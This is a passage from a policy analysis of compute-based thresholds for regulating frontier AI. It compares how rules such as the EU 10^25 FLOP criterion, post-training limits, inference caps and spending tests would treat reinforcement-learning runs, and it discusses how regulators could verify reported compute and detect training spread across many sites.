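Sara Hooker made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argues that compute predicts capability less and less well, because small models often outperform larger ones. She also objects that the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations have no clear scientific basis, and that counting training operations ignores data quality and better training techniques. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a later example of a small model performing well. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small to reach 10^26 operations.

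According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), large pretraining runs also made a regulator's work easier because they were easy to notice and their results were roughly predictable. A short RL run has neither advantage. R1-Zero's run used 512 chips for about eight days, and V3's compute total did not indicate what R1 would be able to do.

Falling costs further weaken a fixed compute threshold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that cost $1,000 in late 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, would cost less than 50 cents now. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both figures are for running models and partly reflect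 cheaper chips, so they don't translate directly into training compute. For training, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 2- to 6-fold a year.

Over three years, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall between 8- and 216-fold, so matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would now take between 4.6 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute of the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it rose between 64- and 125-fold over the same period. A regulator should therefore have lowered the threshold at least eightfold to keep covering the same abilities, or raised it at least 64-fold to cover only the leading models.

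Defenders of thresholds mostly choose the second aim. Heim and Koessler want compute only as a first filter. Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker that missing a capable small model does not defeat the EU's law, because the Commission can designate the model on other grounds. (California has no such power.) They also find the obvious substitutes harder to use. A threshold in dollars would need rules on whether to count spending on staff and experiments, and regulators would have to adjust it as chips got cheaper. A benchmark score is available only after training, and a developer can make a model do badly on purpose. Most of these authors still want capability tests alongside compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold is a compromise, because it draws a sharp line through risks that vary continuously.

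This defence works only if the leading models keep exceeding the threshold. They appear to exceed 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26, although it was among the strongest models of its time. The developers of the strongest models of late 2026 do not appear to have published compute totals, so outsiders cannot confirm that those models exceed 10^26.

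### Revising the number regularly

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. They forecast the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007 models.

One method they consider is setting the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The threshold would adjust automatically, but developers could not plan around it, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose. They lean towards a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously. The largest runs grow so fast that a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for their compute doubling.

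Both companies in the example would fall below a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including the one that ran RL on the scale of Composer 2.5. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would also exclude both if that run used more than 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold excludes many models of little interest to the regulator, but it also excludes developers who do a great deal of RL on a modest base model.

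Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute, capability could rise while total compute barely changed, and thresholds would stop working. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but they believed DeepSeek had used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. DeepSeek's later figures put R1-Zero's RL at roughly 2% of pretraining compute or less, which makes R1 look much more like the failure they describe. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out of detailed reporting any operations that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. That exemption would cover all of R1-Zero's RL.

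Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way for developers to contest their classification. In early 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the systemic-risk criteria, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). These priorities fit together awkwardly, because a higher threshold would leave more models to be identified using those criteria. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers'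 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests two thresholds: one for any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. By his rule of thumb, ten times more inference compute improves a model about as much as five times more pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping well before that point, though developers are quickly raising the limit.

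This proposal would cover both models in the example, because the base is above 10^24 and RL has taught each model to reason at length. It would have covered R1 too. The EU would still need to change its one-third test. Otherwise, the company that added 1% would not count as the provider of its own model.

Ord concedes that a second threshold would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear. The hard part is defining the post-training condition. A law that referred only to RL might not cover models that learned to reason mainly by distillation, as Phi-4-reasoning did. Ord's wording is broad enough to include them, but it may soon exclude very few models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have adopted reasoning models. Once nearly every new general-purpose model meets the condition,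 the rule becomes a plain threshold of 10^24, and many more companies have models above it.

### Counting or capping inference compute

A law could instead address long reasoning directly, by counting or limiting the compute a model uses to answer requests. A total across all requests, however, would reflect a model's popularity more than its capability. A model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so it would use 10^25 FLOP after producing about 156 trillion tokens. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in five months, while an equally capable model with few users might never reach it.

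A limit on each task would better match Ord's concern that someone could use an enormous amount of inference on a few important problems. A single answer of a million tokens uses about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP on the same model, so the limit would have to be many orders of magnitude below any training threshold. Ord's main objection is that such a rule would have to separate dangerous uses of the same model from harmless ones, which is harder than separating dangerous models from harmless ones.

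Ansari rated 20 ways regulators could monitor, verify or restrict inference. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. They also assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Further training can also remove controls built into a model.

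The effect of such a scheme on the two companies in the example would depend on how they offered their models, not on how much RL they used. If they used a commercial cloud service, the service could keep records. However, checking vast numbers of small requests is harder and intrudes more on privacy than checking a few customers who rent thousands of chips. If they published the parameters, people could run the models on their own machines, where the cloud provider's controls have no effect.

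### Fixed limits and weights for reinforcement learning

The 5 × 10^22 FLOP run falls below the EU's one-third threshold because it used a tiny fraction of the base model's compute. It would also fall below the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. A fixed limit on post-training compute would apply regardless of the base model's size.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them specify compute thresholds, and only one gives a figure for post-training. That proposal, by Scher and colleagues (2025), is a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It is meant to halt the development of more powerful AI, so its limits are far stricter than those of any current law. Even so, the cheap run uses half the permitted post-training compute, and R1-Zero's RL also falls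 below the limit. The treaty's training limit would have stopped DeepSeek earlier, when it pretrained V3.

A limit of 10^22 FLOP would cover R1-Zero's RL but not the $18,000 coding run that Together AI describes, which used no more than 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. But at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero's RL cost only about $200,000. A limit low enough to include it would put duties on companies with quite small budgets, and would need lowering again as RL methods improved.

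A law could also keep the present totals but weight RL operations differently from pretraining operations, because their value differs so much. Nobody appears to have proposed such a weight for a law. In the example, the small run would reach 10^25 only if each RL operation counted as 100, and the large run would then count as 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A weight of 0.11, which might suit the late stages of a long run, would lower the second company's total to 8.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. A weight that changed during training could avoid both results, but only if the regulator knew how much each additional operation was worth.

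### Duties for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of individual models. Their illustrative law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's work as a whole, including how it protects its algorithms and screens its staff.

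This approach would avoid many of the problems of counting RL compute. Nobody would have to decide whether discarded rollouts or failed experiments count, or when further training has produced a new model. The company might instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in its models, and report separately before a decision likely to increase either one substantially. It would have to report a large capability gain even if the RL run that produced it used little compute.

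The same run at a small company would remain outside, and the large run might too. At the price DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $48 million, or about $145 million if RL achieves a third of pretraining's utilisation. MiniMax and Z.ai, whose research compute cost $141 million and $216 million in the periods Denain and Wu studied, would probably also have been below the trigger. Cursor might now be covered through its new owner, SpaceX, if the law added up spending across companies under common control.

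Such a rule would also answer the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law already have tests for this, and they expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to how the law should then treat smaller developers.

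A spending threshold also becomes outdated. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $1 billion threshold might not have covered Anthropic in 2023 and is now about a fortieth of its annual rate of spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need changing much less often than a compute threshold. Legislators would at least find spending easier to follow than compute.

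The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a law that covers all the activities of any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26, and California already reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue. Lawfare reports that US officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The organisation would still need to define a frontier developer, which would again raise the choice between compute and spending.

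| Rule | RL with 5 × 10^22 FLOP | RL with 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU compute criteria | Not covered | Covered |
| EU threshold raised to 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Second threshold at 10^24 for reasoning models | Model covered, but the one-third test excuses the company | Covered |
| Limit on inference compute | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| Fixed post-training limit of 10^23 | Below the limit | Above the limit |
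| Each RL operation counted as 100 | Just reaches 10^25 | Covered |
| $1 billion developer test | Covered only if the company is large | Covered only if the company is large |

### Checking a reported total

Any rule based on compute needs a reliable total, but regulators currently rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the other jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check those figures. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that this problem makes enforcing compute rules fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

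Outsiders can estimate pretraining compute reasonably well when a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues examined, the token method and the hardware method differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. RL compute is much harder to estimate because developers rarely publish how many tokens a model generated or how many it trained on. For this reason, Epoch AI's early estimate for R1 was too high by a factor of about ten or more. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of a leading reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation.

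They first suggest checking a declared total by making developers report it using both methods. The regulator would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. It could also estimate the total itself from the energy the chips used. Comparing the figures would expose careless errors, but a dishonest developer could invent figures that agree.

An honest developer could also fail the test if it kept poor records of its RL. Totals calculated from DeepSeek's published figures for R1-Zero can differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the answer length and utilisation assumed. A developer's logs would show both values, so a regulator needs the logs as well as the two totals.

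Cloud companies' rental records could provide a more independent check. A customer renting tens of thousands of closely connected chips is probably training a large model. RL rollouts are harder to recognise because generating them looks much like serving customers, and the work can be spread across several places. Composer 2's rollouts came partly from Fireworks AI's clusters and partly from chips that normally served Cursor's customers. To check its total, a regulator would have needed records from more than one company and a way to separate training from ordinary use.

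The Commission would also have trouble obtaining those records. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their chips or belong to the same company as the cloud provider. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof.

Finding undeclared training runs requires other methods. Governments could make cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Governments could also keep a register of large computing clusters. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Employees could report violations too, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own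 activity for inspectors, but the technology is not ready and would need worldwide cooperation.

Erben and colleagues also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Scaling laws make this plausible for pretraining, but efficient RL and distillation produce the same pattern. R1 would have attracted an investigation even if DeepSeek had reported every operation correctly. Such an investigation might still be useful, since a regulator should probably examine a model that outperforms its compute.

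For RL, a developer's token logs are probably the best starting point for checking compute totals. The program that updates the model has to collect the rollouts it trains on, even if chips elsewhere generated them. If developers also had to log the rollouts they discarded, a regulator could use the logs and the number of active parameters to calculate the compute for generation and updates. The Commission can already request technical documentation from developers, so this would require clearer reporting instructions more than new technology.

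### Training spread across many sites

Registers of large clusters are based on the assumption that training needs large clusters. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this assumption with a simulation. In the simulation, a well-funded developer wants to hide a pretraining run from a regulator who monitors every site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The developer divides the work among many smaller sites, connects them through ordinary internet lines and has up to two years to finish.

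| Training compute | Estimated cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

At 10^25 FLOP, spreading the work out costs about three times as much as using a single cluster, and the gap grows quickly at larger scales. It also produces a weaker model for the same compute. Hiding the 10^26 FLOP run would cost a developer billions of dollars, and Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be no better than one trained efficiently in a single cluster with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly GPT-4's training scale.

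These figures are uncertain, especially the largest ones. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26, and the simulation extrapolates from still smaller experiments. It also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and is willing to risk discovery for two years. But the methods are improving, and Rahman made pessimistic assumptions about how well they work at larger scales.

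Rahman chose pretraining because it is the hardest stage to spread across sites. RL needs less communication between sites, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model whose developers ran RL on computers around the world. The small run in the example would be even easier to overlook, because it would not stand out among a cloud company's customers.

Rahman concludes that the most effective countermeasures are tracking chips from the point of sale, rewarding whistleblowers, and requiring sites to be registered according to their memory as well as their speed. Ordinary investigation and inspections would support these measures. Hiding a run across many sites takes more chips than training in one place, so a good register of chip owners makes it harder to assemble the hardware unnoticed. For now the extra cost makes such schemes unattractive, and a developer could cheat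 today's laws much more cheaply by reporting a false total.
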